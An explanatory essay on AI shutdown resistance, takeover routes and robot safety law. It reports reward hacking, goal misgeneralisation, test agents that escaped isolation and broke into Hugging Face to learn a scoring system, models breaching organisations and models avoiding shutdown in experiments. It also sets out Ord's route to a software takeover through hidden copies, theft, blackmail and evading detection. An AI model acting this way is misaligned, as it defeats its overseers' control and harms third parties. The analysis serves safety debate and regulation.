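Sometimes the reward itself doesn't match what the makers want. In *Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was trained to grasp objects using people's judgements of short video clips. It learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which made it look as if it was grasping the object, and people rewarded it for that.

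A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to reach a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. It still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it had learned to run to the right rather than to get the coin. Nobody could have noticed this during training, because both goals led to the same behaviour.

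Neither of these systems was dangerous. The problem becomes serious if a machine with an unintended goal is also capable enough to work out that people would correct it. Bostrom says one way to predict a machine's behaviour is to look at the goals its designers meant to give it, but this works only if they succeeded.

Robots that learn by imitation, such as those running Physical Intelligence's π0.7, are less worrying because nothing in their training directly favours resisting shutdown. The planning model that chooses their next step could be more worrying, because AI companies now commonly train language models by rewarding them for completing tasks.

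### The objection from evolution

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the fear of robots confuses intelligence with motivation. In *We’re told to fear robots*, a Popular Science article adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and argues that being smart is not the same as wanting something. Jet planes fly better than eagles, he notes, but nobody worries that they will carry off our cattle. In human brains, reasoning comes with a desire to dominate rivals and amass resources, because natural selection is a competition. A machine that people designed need not have such desires, and could just as easily resemble the shmoos of an old American comic strip, clever creatures that barbecue themselves for people to eat.

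Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* that AI never needed to evolve and so never developed the survival instinct that leads to an impulse to dominate. LeCun has also said that even among people, the smartest are not usually the ones in charge.

These arguments rule out the resentful robots of *R.U.R.* and undermine Kevin Warwick's forecast, which relied on machines acquiring a "will to survive". But they don't refute Bostrom, who separates intelligence from motivation as firmly as Pinker does and warns against attributing human feelings to machines. This separation worries Bostrom because a machine could then have almost any goal. An off switch is an obstacle to many goals, even for a machine with no survival instinct, such as Russell's coffee robot.

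The philosopher Maarten Boudry makes a more difficult version of the objection in *What Does AI Want?*. He thinks the word "goal" covers two different things. Evolved creatures have drives that they can't give up and stay the same across situations, whereas programs have narrow targets that depend on context. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* adds that people control the goals of a properly designed AI system from outside, so it need not develop ambitions of its own.

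If Boudry is right, a machine would have a reason to resist people only while its task lasts. LeCun made this point in his reply to Russell, saying that you can turn the robot off once it has brought the coffee. The French site Parlons Futur also reproduces the reply.

Bostrom offers a limited answer to this. A machine told to make exactly 32 paperclips could never be certain that it had succeeded, so it might keep counting them and acquiring resources for further checks. A coffee robot could likewise keep checking the cup. But this happens only if the machine's reward includes no penalty for checking. If the robot is already 99.9% sure that it has delivered the coffee, another check can add at most 0.001 to its expected reward, and even a tiny penalty for using time or electricity would make it stop. LeCun is therefore right about small errands, provided the designers include such a penalty.

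His reply doesn't work for ongoing jobs. A robot that keeps a household supplied with breakfast never finishes its work, and a digital agronomist like the one Mirsky imagines would plan across many seasons. Companies have good commercial reason to build such machines, because customers don't want to repeat every instruction. Whether machines will have lasting goals depends less on evolution than on what people choose to build and what training produces by accident.

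### The objection from engineering

Pinker also argues that engineers would not leave such a danger in place. In one common scenario, an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town because its instructions did not mention the people living there. Pinker considers stories like this self-refuting because they assume that designers gifted enough to build an all-powerful machine would foolishly give it control without testing it, and that a machine brilliant enough to rewire human brains would fail to understand a simple request. He sees understanding what a speaker means and balancing conflicting goals as part of intelligence, rather than separate features that an engineer might forget to add.

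Pinker argues in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* that engineers develop AI step by step, test it before they use it and keep adjusting it for safety. He quotes Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about building bridges "that don't fall down", because that is what building a bridge means. Pinker also says that gloomy forecasters underestimate laws, norms and institutions. For example, rich countries have long had the technology to put a government camera in every bar and bedroom, but have not done so.

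LeCun's version, in the exchange with Russell, is more technical. He says people would have to be very foolish to give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and incompetent to leave themselves no way to add more later.

Designers could protect the switch in Russell's example by subtracting a penalty *d* from the robot's reward whenever it tampers with the switch. If *p* is the chance of a shutdown, tampering raises the robot's expected reward by *p* and lowers it by *d*, so the robot leaves the switch alone as long as *d* is larger than *p*. A penalty of 0.1 protects the switch if the chance of a shutdown is 1%, but not if it is 20%. A penalty of more than 1 always protects it, because delivering the coffee is never worth more than 1.

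But a penalty covers only what its designers thought of. This robot might still lock the kitchen door so that nobody could reach the switch. LeCun would then add a penalty for locking doors, which is a reasonable way to deal with a weak machine. A more capable one might resist the change because it would then deliver less coffee, just as Omohundro's chess robot refuses to switch to checkers.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, a group that includes Russell, suggest a different approach in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). Their robot is unsure what the person wants. Say there is a 70% chance that fetching the coffee is worth 1 to the person, and a 30% chance that it does harm worth −1, perhaps because the cup would scald a child. The robot's aim is to do what is good for the person, and the person knows which case applies. If the robot disables its switch and carries on, the expected value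 is

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

If it leaves the switch alone, the person stops it in the harmful case, which is then worth 0, and the expected value is

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

A robot that aims to do what a person wants, but is unsure what that is, has a reason to let the person switch it off. That reason disappears if the robot becomes certain it knows what the person wants, and it weakens if the person often makes mistakes. Developers also have no reliable way yet to make sure that training produces such an objective. Still, the example shows that a capable machine with a goal need not resist its owners.

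Pinker's claim about understanding has partly held up. Today's language models usually understand what a person means, so a machine now seems less likely to flood a town by taking an instruction too literally. But understanding an instruction is different from following it. A tax adviser who exploits a loophole may know exactly what the legislators intended. Pinker himself says goals are separate from intelligence, which implies that a machine could be smart enough to understand its makers' wishes and still have a goal that conflicts with them.

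Testing is a strong safeguard when a product behaves the same way in the test as it does afterwards, but a machine with an unintended goal might behave well in a test because failing would lead to correction. Bostrom similarly argues that machines that cooperate with people as a means to some other end could stop as soon as cooperation no longer helped. Testing is still useful because a machine would have to be very capable to pass every test while hiding a conflicting goal, and less capable ones would probably reveal such a goal first.

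The two sides disagree less than they appear to. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) says he expected audiences to accept the problem and start working out how to design safe systems, and was surprised by how fiercely some objected. He recommends building machines with cooperative goals and creating laws to restrain the others, which is close to what Pinker and LeCun expect to happen anyway. The two sides still dispute the fourth premise, that nothing will outweigh a machine's reasons to resist. Pinker and LeCun think ordinary competence will ensure that something does, while Omohundro and Bostrom think this will take special effort that developers might not make. Unintended goals from training support the latter view more strongly than the chess robot does.

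### Is the argument too speculative?

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make a broader criticism in *AI going rogue?*, a review of academic writing on existential risk from AI. They read 81 papers, chosen from 233 entries in two large journal databases after removing duplicates and less relevant work. Many of the papers define dangerous AI by consciousness, sentience or self-awareness, and assume AI will eventually develop these states without explaining how more computing would produce them. One assumes that AI will develop motives once it becomes aware of its own mortality. The papers often calculate probabilities, which Bareis and colleagues think makes guesses look precise. Hardly any discuss the chips, investment or political conditions that an uncontrollable AI would need.

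Bareis and colleagues conclude that these scenarios are "wishful worries" rather than plausible futures that policymakers must prioritize. They fear that focusing on them distracts from harm AI already causes, such as through its use in policing vulnerable groups.

The criticism about consciousness is fair to papers whose arguments depend on it, but Omohundro's and Bostrom's do not. A coffee robot only has to compare plans, which it can do whether or not it feels anything. The complaint about missing material conditions applies to Bostrom's paper, which assumes very advanced technology and discusses self-copying space probes without considering who would build the first factory. That omission matters to whether a machine could carry out its plans, but not to whether it would have a reason to make them.

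The review also doesn't show that any of the four premises is false. Bareis and colleagues say that nobody can prove or disprove such futures, only judge how plausible they are. They also acknowledge that their databases miss part of the debate, much of which takes place in books and blogs. They ran their search in September 2024, before the events that now provide the most direct evidence.

### What AI agents did in 2025 and 2026

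Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, disagrees with LeCun. According to Fortune, he warns that companies racing to build better AI could create machines with "preservation goals" of their own. Futurism's *Drive to Survive* reports that some language models have tried to avoid shutdown or replacement in experiments. However, a contributor to a Human Progress discussion says the same models comply when the wording or setting changes.

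Events outside such experiments are harder to dismiss as role-play. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. About 1,200 of them were supposed to be working in isolation, but they found a way to communicate, gained access to the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had approved, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to find out how the test's scoring system worked, rather than to steal the answers.

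Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

Ten days later, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during security tests since April. The news agency Anadolu reports in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that harmful software from one of the models ran on 15 systems. The tests had configuration errors, so people are partly to blame. The errors also make it harder to tell whether the models disregarded a limit or never had a clear one.

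These cases show that capable agents sometimes go beyond what anyone authorised, and that they can cause damage without malice. The attack on Hugging Face fits Omohundro's argument quite well, because knowing how a test is scored helps an agent to score well, just as money for chess books helps his robot to win. The attack also fits the idea of an unintended goal, since a system rewarded for high scores might come to pursue the score rather than the skill it is meant to measure. We can't tell from the apparent motive alone which explanation is right, and both could be.

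The cases don't show a lasting aim to displace people. An interest in how one test is scored is very far from such an aim, and about 500 of OpenAI's agents did not join the attack. The agents' job in the test was also to hack, so by breaking into a real company they took their task too far rather than taking up a new one. Better evidence of a lasting aim would be agents that pursued the same objective across unrelated tasks for weeks, hid it from their overseers and neglected their assigned work for it.

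The July 2026 break-in gives some support to both sides of the older debate. Pinker wrote in 2018 that no AI program had made a move towards taking over the laboratory or enslaving its programmers. The break-in was not such a move either, and people stopped it. But Pinker also relied on developers to test their systems before use, and this damage happened during a test. The agents broke in to pursue a narrow goal that lasted a few days, without the permanent drives that Boudry considers typical of evolved creatures. A goal like that would not be enough to keep control of anything for long.

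All of these agents were software, but a robot whose planning model behaved like them could have the same problem. If it were told to finish a repair by noon, it might force open a locked storeroom to get a tool, without any hostility towards the person who locked the door. It would be less dangerous than Omohundro's chess robot as long as people could still stop it, and whether they could would depend on its physical power as well as its goals.

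## Could machines overpower people, with or without robots?

The philosopher Toby Ord calls it a misconception that an AI takeover would require robots. In *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (Nautilus, 2020), an extract from his book *The Precipice*, he points out that Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan gained power by using words to get millions of others to fight for them, not through their own physical strength. An AI system that could persuade, pay or threaten enough people could get them to do its physical work.

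### Taking power without a body

In one possible route that Ord describes, the system hides copies of itself on computers around the world, so deleting the original would not get rid of it. It takes over other people's machines, steals money, and uses the money, along with blackmail and propaganda, to recruit human helpers. Ord thinks it would then be as powerful as a well-funded criminal underworld and much harder to eliminate. He adds that human criminals have already used all of these methods.

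Ord's argument is weaker on how the system would get from there to controlling the world. He suggests that it might improve its own intelligence, invent new technology or manipulate world leaders, but no criminal organisation has risen to world power in these ways. He points out that a few people, such as Genghis Khan, have acquired a large share of global power, and that humanity itself grew from a minor species of fewer than a million to one that controls its own future. But many more ambitious people failed, and humanity's rise took tens of thousands of years.

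Ord himself called the case speculative in 2020 and said no AI system of the time could do any of this. In the November 2025 interview *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, he described how the perceived risk had gone from speculative to serious, partly because reinforcement learning had led language models to pursue goals and sometimes deceive people.

OpenAI's agents completed an early part of Ord's route in July 2026 by getting onto the internet and breaking into Hugging Face's servers, but there is no sign that they recruited human helpers. According to Axios, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. They would first have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown. Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?* describes a disagreement among contributors to *MIT Technology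 Review*. One sees no realistic way for AI with present capabilities to kill everyone, while another is more cautious.

A takeover that relied on human helpers would also have to stay secret for a long time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it took 300 separate acts and that each had a 1% chance of alerting someone who could stop it. The chance of getting through all 300 unnoticed would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, or about 5%.

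If the system were so careful that each act carried only a 0.1% risk, its chance would rise to 74%. Several copies could also try separately. Twenty independent attempts with a 5% chance each would give a 64% chance that at least one succeeded. However, real attempts would not be independent, because people who discovered one would look for others. The chance that Ord's route would work therefore depends heavily on how much better than people the system is at avoiding detection.

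Other AI systems might also help people to resist. Holden Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that a large number of AI systems could be dangerous even without bodies. He addresses the objection that many companies and governments would have AI, so none could bring down civilisation alone. That balance would protect people only if the systems stayed loyal to their different owners. Systems with similar training might have similar unintended goals and work together. OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents did cooperate, but they all came from one company, so the incident is weak evidence of what rival companies' systems would do.

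### Who would keep the power on?

AI systems without bodies would need people to keep them running. Chips fail, cooling pumps leak and storms bring down power lines. If an AI system killed the people who repair these things, or drove them away, it would eventually stop working.

An AI system's dependence on human labour gives workers some power, but not necessarily control. A technician replacing a failed server may not know who ultimately gave the order. Others might know but be well paid or afraid to refuse. A strike would work only if enough people joined it and the system couldn't find replacements. Cutting the electricity would also hurt the strikers, because hospitals and water pumps use the same grid. Occupying armies have often ruled hostile populations whose labour they needed, so an AI system could plausibly do the same for a while.

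Robots would therefore matter more for keeping control than for seizing it. An AI system could seize control with human helpers and existing computers, but to keep it for decades against its technicians' wishes, it would eventually need machines to replace them. In Binder's model, people remain essential for years while a robot economy grows. A system already in control could have people build the robots during those years, as long as they kept obeying it.

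Robots could still make it easier to seize control in the first place. RAND, an American research organisation that works on national security, examined this danger in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* in September 2025. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that millions of robots might one day be a "software update away" from serving an attacker, either human or AI. They include driverless cars, drones and household machines as well as humanoids. Together, these robots would far outnumber the American soldiers and federal employees meant to protect the public from them.

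How much harm a hijacked robot could do depends on its body. A robot vacuum cleaner can do little harm, but a strong humanoid with good hands could do much of what a human attacker could, though few capable humanoids exist for now. Vermeer and colleagues worry most about robots that combine mobility, dexterity and powerful onboard computers. Onboard computers matter because a robot controlled from a distant data centre would probably stop working if someone cut the connection. Vermeer's team recommends more specialised robots, but acknowledges that robots' benefits will outweigh the risks in most settings.

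An AI system could also act physically through machines that aren't usually called robots. In a RAND scenario exercise, the AI controls water and power supplies as well as robots and drones. But a control system can't replace a worn-out valve, so the AI would still need people or robots for repairs.

### How hard would extinction be?

Michael Vermeer also led RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he explains that his team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They asked whether AI could kill every human, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

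The team considered three kinds of threat.

| Threat | Finding |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction, although the war would be cataclysmic |
| Disease | Possible; the team could not tell how likely |
| Deliberate heating of the climate | A true extinction threat, but the team could not say how AI would be instrumental |

People are hard to wipe out because there are so many of them and they live almost everywhere. A disease that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would leave about 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. He concludes that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible, and that none of the scenarios could happen by accident.

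According to the study, an AI would need all four of the following to succeed:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control of important physical systems
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and to avoid detection
- the ability to keep running without human maintainers

The last requirement is a serious obstacle. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the study's conclusion that once a pandemic had killed enough people, "the infrastructure that AI currently depends on for functionality would almost certainly shut down". An AI would have to keep running long after that to find the survivors. At first it could use human helpers instead of robots, but it would be trying to kill them too.

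The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, objects in a reply titled *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that the study gives no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to these three methods. This is a fair criticism, because the study can't rule out extinction by some other method. But critics who claim that an unknown method would work don't offer much evidence either. One reader complained that the reply should have described at least one such method.

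The group's stronger objection is that people could lose control without going extinct. Conquerors usually break their opponents' ability or will to resist rather than killing them all. In 1940, the Dutch surrendered after a German bombing raid on Rotterdam killed about 1,150 of the country's nine million people. Once in control, an AI could take as long as it liked to pursue its other goals, including human extinction.

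The Rotterdam example shows how few deaths can make a country surrender, but the Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country. Without human forces or robots to occupy a territory, an AI would find it much harder to turn one frightening attack into lasting rule. Allied armies freed the Netherlands within five years, but a worldwide takeover would leave no outside army to reverse it.

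The reader who had wanted an example also thought the group was changing the question, since RAND had deliberately studied only extinction. RAND did limit its study that way, and its conclusion about extinction is reasonable, but that conclusion is much less reassuring about whether machines could overrun people. To do that, an AI would not need the first capability on the list, a wish to exterminate people, and it could do without the fourth for as long as human technicians kept working.

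### Losing power without a fight

In RAND's panel discussion *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), researcher Benjamin Boudreaux is more worried about a slow-moving catastrophe, like climate change, in which AI weakens institutions and people's ability to direct their own lives. He says this would not require AGI or sentient machines.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that institutions serve people because they depend on people. The argument extends well beyond taxes, because governments also need people as soldiers, police and officials. Britain gave the vote to most men and many women in 1918, after a war in which it had needed millions of them as soldiers and munitions workers. Historians disagree about how much the war contributed to the reform, but it is hard to govern a country when the people who keep it running refuse to cooperate.

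Automation could remove this source of influence in stages. Revenue from taxes on wages would shrink first, as AI systems replace office workers. Robots would then take over factories and transport, so strikes would no longer stop production. If robots also replace soldiers and police, the government could ignore protests without worrying whether its forces will obey. Culture may also change if AI systems produce most of the news and entertainment, because the ideas that spread best are not necessarily good for people.

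David Krueger, one of Kulveit's co-authors, says in the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that people are handing increasing power to AI, including decisions about whom to kill in war. One of the co-authors writes in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* that people could lose all power, quickly or gradually, and considers this more likely than not unless AI development changes course. But this transfer of power alone does not justify such a high probability, because it explains why people's influence might decline but not how far.

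Pensioners are a good reason to doubt that people must work to keep their political influence. They do little paid work and rarely serve in armies, but rich democracies spend heavily on them and politicians compete for their votes. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners are protected by younger people who still work, pay taxes and expect to grow old themselves. There has never been a society in which hardly anyone's labour mattered, so pensioners' influence today is only weak evidence about what would happen in one.

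Oil-rich states, which Binder also uses as a comparison, come closer to not needing their citizens' taxes, and several of them are dictatorships. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. But its government still taxes millions of workers, so Norway is only weak evidence that strong institutions can survive when a government no longer needs its citizens' taxes.

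People might also make up for lost wages by sharing the machines' profits. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982. The program's long survival supports the optimistic view, but in 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Alaskans could vote him out, but a payment would be much less secure if its recipients had no way to put pressure on the government.

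AI could also make people more powerful. An assistant acting in its user's interests could explain a complicated law, spot a harmful contract, or help thousands of people with the same complaint organise. Kulveit and colleagues answer that competition would push companies and countries to automate even if everyone saw the danger. Their argument is strongest for competition between countries, because no world government can make them all slow down. Within a country, a law can bind every competitor, as minimum wage laws already do.

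Jonathan Welburn, another member of the RAND panel, fears a collapse in which the owners of technology hold all the wealth and make all the decisions. He expects even this to be temporary, because people could still adopt policies that prevent the worst, although it could do harm for generations. The timing of political action is crucial, because people have the most bargaining power before automation has gone very far, when the danger still looks remote. If governments came to depend on a few AI companies for most of their revenue while voters' wishes had less and less effect on policy, that would be good evidence that Kulveit and colleagues were right.

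### When people own the robots

A small group of people could also use robots to seize power. *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* includes such power grabs and economic disempowerment among the risks Ord discusses.

Until now, anyone who wanted to seize a country by force has needed many people to cooperate. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow collapsed within three days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. A robot would follow such an order unless its makers had designed it to refuse. Armies already use partly autonomous weapons, but a group that wanted to rule would also need robots to police, guard buildings and control crowds.

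A robot army would look much the same to people in the street whether a general or an AI system commanded it. Vermeer and colleagues discuss hostile states and AI systems together because either could misuse the same machines. But if a general were in command, machines would not have overrun humanity, because a human could still stop them. Human rulers also grow old, quarrel with their allies and sometimes negotiate.

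The two dangers also need different safeguards. Robots that always obey their owners can't overthrow them, but they would be ideal for a coup. Robots that refused illegal orders would make a coup harder, but their makers would have to let them disobey people in some situations, and a robot with bad judgement might disobey when it shouldn't. Requiring several independent people to approve dangerous orders would help with both problems, but it would fail against a coup if the approvers were all in the same group. It would also fail against an AI system that could deceive the approvers or bypass the approval process.

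A group that seized power would still need technicians, just as an AI system would. If robots could do all the repairs, the rulers would not have to fear a strike, and their rule might last much longer than Welburn expects.

### How the routes compare

The speeds in the table are rough judgements, since none of these events has happened.

| Route | Need for robots | Need for hostile intent | Speed | Chance to notice and intervene |
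|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent uprising | Essential from the start | Yes, in the machines | Days to years | Easy to notice, but perhaps too late to stop |
| Takeover by software | Useful at first, essential for lasting independence | A conflicting goal is enough | Perhaps sudden, after hidden preparation | Best before the system has money, copies and helpers |
| Gradual replacement | Needed for the final stage | None | Years to decades | Many years, but people must agree to act |
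| Seizure by robot owners | Essential if soldiers and police would refuse | Yes, in people | Days, after years of preparation | Large robot forces are visible, but secret control of them may not be |

These routes could also combine. Gradual replacement would put AI systems in charge of power stations, factories and perhaps armies, which would make a later software takeover much easier. Similarly, a general who replaced soldiers with robots would no longer have to worry about soldiers refusing orders, but would have no soldiers to help if the robots stopped obeying.

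## What do present laws require, and why might they be enough?

Robots can become numerous enough to be dangerous only if people build, sell and run them, and laws already govern all three. These laws have little in common with the most famous laws of robotics, which are fictional.

### Asimov's laws and real ones

Isaac Asimov introduced his Three Laws in the 1942 short story "Runaround". A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey people unless that would break the first law, and it must protect itself unless that would break either of the others. Asimov later added a law that overrides these three and forbids harm to humanity as a whole.

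Asimov's robots have the laws built into their brains, and many of his plots show how this goes wrong. In "Runaround", a robot on Mercury receives a casual order to fetch selenium from a pool that could damage it. Its duty to obey and its duty to protect itself cancel out, so it circles the pool until a man risks his life and the first law overrides both.

Nobody knows how to build such laws into a real robot, because developers have no reliable way to train a model to avoid everything a person would call harm. Real laws instead bind the people and companies that make, sell and operate robots. Two British research councils wrote in 2011 that "Humans, not robots, are responsible agents." A robot that crushes someone's foot has not broken the law, although its maker may have. The law can work even if the robot doesn't understand or care about it, as long as the people responsible for the robot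 can lose money, their permission to trade or their freedom.

### A humanoid goes on sale in Europe

Suppose a company wants to sell a two-legged robot that runs on a vision-language-action model and moves boxes in European warehouses. From 20 January 2027, the robot will have to comply with the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces a 2006 directive. The regulation will also apply in Northern Ireland, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly document that gives the same date.

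The regulation applies to manufacturers, importers and distributors. A company that builds machines only for its own use also counts as a manufacturer, so a firm whose robots built more robots for its own factories would have to meet the requirements. The regulation does not cover weapons, machines specially designed for the military or police, most road vehicles, or research machines for temporary use in laboratories.

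The company first assesses how the robot could hurt people and decides what to do about those risks. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery*, as adopted in 2023, extends this assessment to changes the company expects after the robot leaves the factory, including planned software updates and intended changes in behaviour as the robot becomes more autonomous.

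Next come the design requirements. For machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that work with varying levels of autonomy, the European Union requires control systems that meet three conditions:

- The machine does not act beyond "its defined task and movement space".
- People can correct it at all times to keep it safe.
- It can record data on the safety decisions of its software, and the company keeps these data for a year.

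Other requirements apply to every machine. Neither the operator nor the machine may change the machine's settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while it is learning. Nothing may prevent the machine from stopping once someone has given the stop command. The machine must withstand foreseeable attacks by outsiders, collect evidence of any tampering with its software, and keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. These requirements address the danger that Vermeer and colleagues describe, in which an attacker takes over many robots through a software update.

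In effect, European law already forbids selling a robot whose design could leave people unable to correct or stop it. Russell's coffee robot, which disables its own off switch, would be illegal. Lawmakers had injuries such as crushed hands in mind, not a takeover, but the requirement applies regardless of why a machine might resist correction.

The task limit suits a warehouse robot, whose maker can define the job as moving boxes on a certain floor. Mobile machines have a similar limit. *The new machinery regulation is published*, a summary by CEMA, the European association of farm machinery makers, explains that an autonomous mobile machine must stay in a defined working area, with physical borders or obstacle detection. It can also have a supervisor, who receives alerts and can stop it, restart it or bring it to a safe position. A household robot that does whatever its owner asks is harder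 to fit into a defined task, and its maker would have to judge how broad a definition the authorities would accept.

Stopping a humanoid safely is difficult too. The regulation requires an emergency stop that works as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. Cutting the power usually makes an industrial arm safer, but a humanoid needs power to stay upright. Some humanoids now weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kg), according to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Mint, and a safety engineer quoted there warns that one could fall and crush someone if it loses power. The regulation allows a machine to stop without cutting the power to its motors if it monitors and maintains the stop, and exempts machines from having an emergency stop if one would not lessen the risk. The German company Neura Robotics says its 80 kg humanoid first tries to regain its balance and, if that fails,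 collapses onto itself instead of toppling over.

### Who checks the robot

Before selling a robot, the company must show that the robot meets the requirements, a procedure called conformity assessment. For most machines, the manufacturer does this itself by compiling technical documentation, signing a declaration and attaching the CE mark. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories for which an outside body must do the assessment. Four are familiar workshop hazards, such as vehicle lifts. The other two cover safety functions that use machine learning with self-evolving behaviour, either as separate components or as systems built into a machine.

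Whether the humanoid needs an outside check therefore depends on which of its parts use machine learning. If a learned vision system decides when the robot must stop for a person, an outside body may have to assess that system. If a conventional safety controller makes that decision and the learned model only moves boxes, the company can normally certify the robot on its own. The boundary is uncertain because the regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". Intertek (2025), a commercial testing company, thinks the term covers far more than many engineers would assume.

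An outside body may not issue a certificate for a product that fails the requirements. National authorities can also act after the sale. If they find a robot breaks the rules, they first order the company to fix it. If the company doesn't, they must restrict or ban the robot's sale, or have it withdrawn or recalled. If neither the European Commission nor another member state objects within three months, the measure counts as justified, and all 27 member states must restrict the product.

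The authorities may act against a robot that meets every requirement if they find that it still puts people at risk. This power matters for new technology because it covers hazards that lawmakers did not foresee. The Commission can also add categories of machines to the list for stricter assessment, including when it is unclear how to assess the risks of a new technology.

Customers also have duties. A warehouse owner who changed the robot in a way its manufacturer had not planned for, such as by installing another company's AI model, would have to repeat the conformity assessment if the change created a hazard that required significant new protective measures. Each member state sets its own penalties for infringements, which may include criminal penalties in serious cases, and must report its penalty rules to the Commission by 20 October 2026.

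### What the 2026 amendment changed

The European Union also has a general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act of 2024, which places extra duties on "high-risk" AI systems, including some that keep machines safe. A humanoid could have come under both laws, and Perlo and colleagues complained that the overlap created confusing requirements for robots.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, removes most of this overlap. It moves machinery to a different list in the AI Act, so most of the high-risk duties no longer apply to machines directly. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. These must cover risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity, monitoring after the sale and reports of serious incidents.

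*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, a guide to the amendment, describes the protection as moved rather than dropped. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, agrees that this is the aim but says the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. That caution is reasonable, because nobody can yet check whether the new requirements will be as strict as the old ones. But the Commission has a binding duty to write them by a deadline, so the amendment is not simply deregulation. For about 18 months from January 2027, robot makers will have to meet the Machinery Regulation's own requirements without the Commission's additions.

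The amendment also changes which AI counts as a safety component. AI that only automates work or adds convenience does not perform a safety function. But a component still counts if its failure would endanger people, so the model that controls a humanoid robot's arms could qualify even if the robot only moves boxes.

### Who pays for an injury

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier for a warehouse worker to win compensation if a robot breaks their arm. The worker has to show that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that go on sale after that date.

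Software, including AI, counts as a product under the directive. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes the robot was defective. It presumes the same if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred. A maker that ignores the Machinery Regulation's requirements therefore risks both a ban and a weaker position in court. A judge must also consider the effect of any ability the robot has to keep learning after the sale, and the company remains liable for defects in updates it controls. The directive sets no upper limit on compensation. If the maker is outside the European Union, the injured person can claim against the importer.

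Liability can make carelessness expensive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a $2,000 sensor would prevent one serious injury a year for every 1,000 robots. Fitting it to 10,000 robots would cost $20 million. Leaving it out would lead to ten more injuries a year, or 50 over five years. At $1 million each, the company would have to pay $50 million, so even a manager who cared only about profit would buy the sensor.

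### Technical standards

Laws such as the Machinery Regulation set goals, and technical standards give engineers a way to meet them. Standards are usually voluntary, but in Europe a product that follows an officially recognised one is legally presumed to comply with the law. A company that does not follow the standards has to prove by other means that its robot is safe.

The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which ISO revised in 2025. One part covers the robot and the other covers its installation in a workplace. The revision added cybersecurity requirements and limits on how hard a robot may press or strike a person in a shared workspace. ISO wrote the standard mainly for robot arms, which stay where they are mounted.

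Walking robots also need a standard that covers the danger of losing their balance. An ISO expert panel is working on one for humanoids and expects to publish it by mid-2028, according to Mint. EUROGIP reports that officially recognised standards on AI under the Machinery Regulation are not yet available either. Makers may use standards written for the AI Act until then, and the Machinery Regulation's basic safety requirements apply regardless.

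China published a national framework of standards for humanoid robots and embodied AI in early 2026. It covers components, complete robots and their uses, and has a separate part on safety and ethics. The framework is largely a plan for standards that committees will write later, and many Chinese standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them.

### Driverless vehicles

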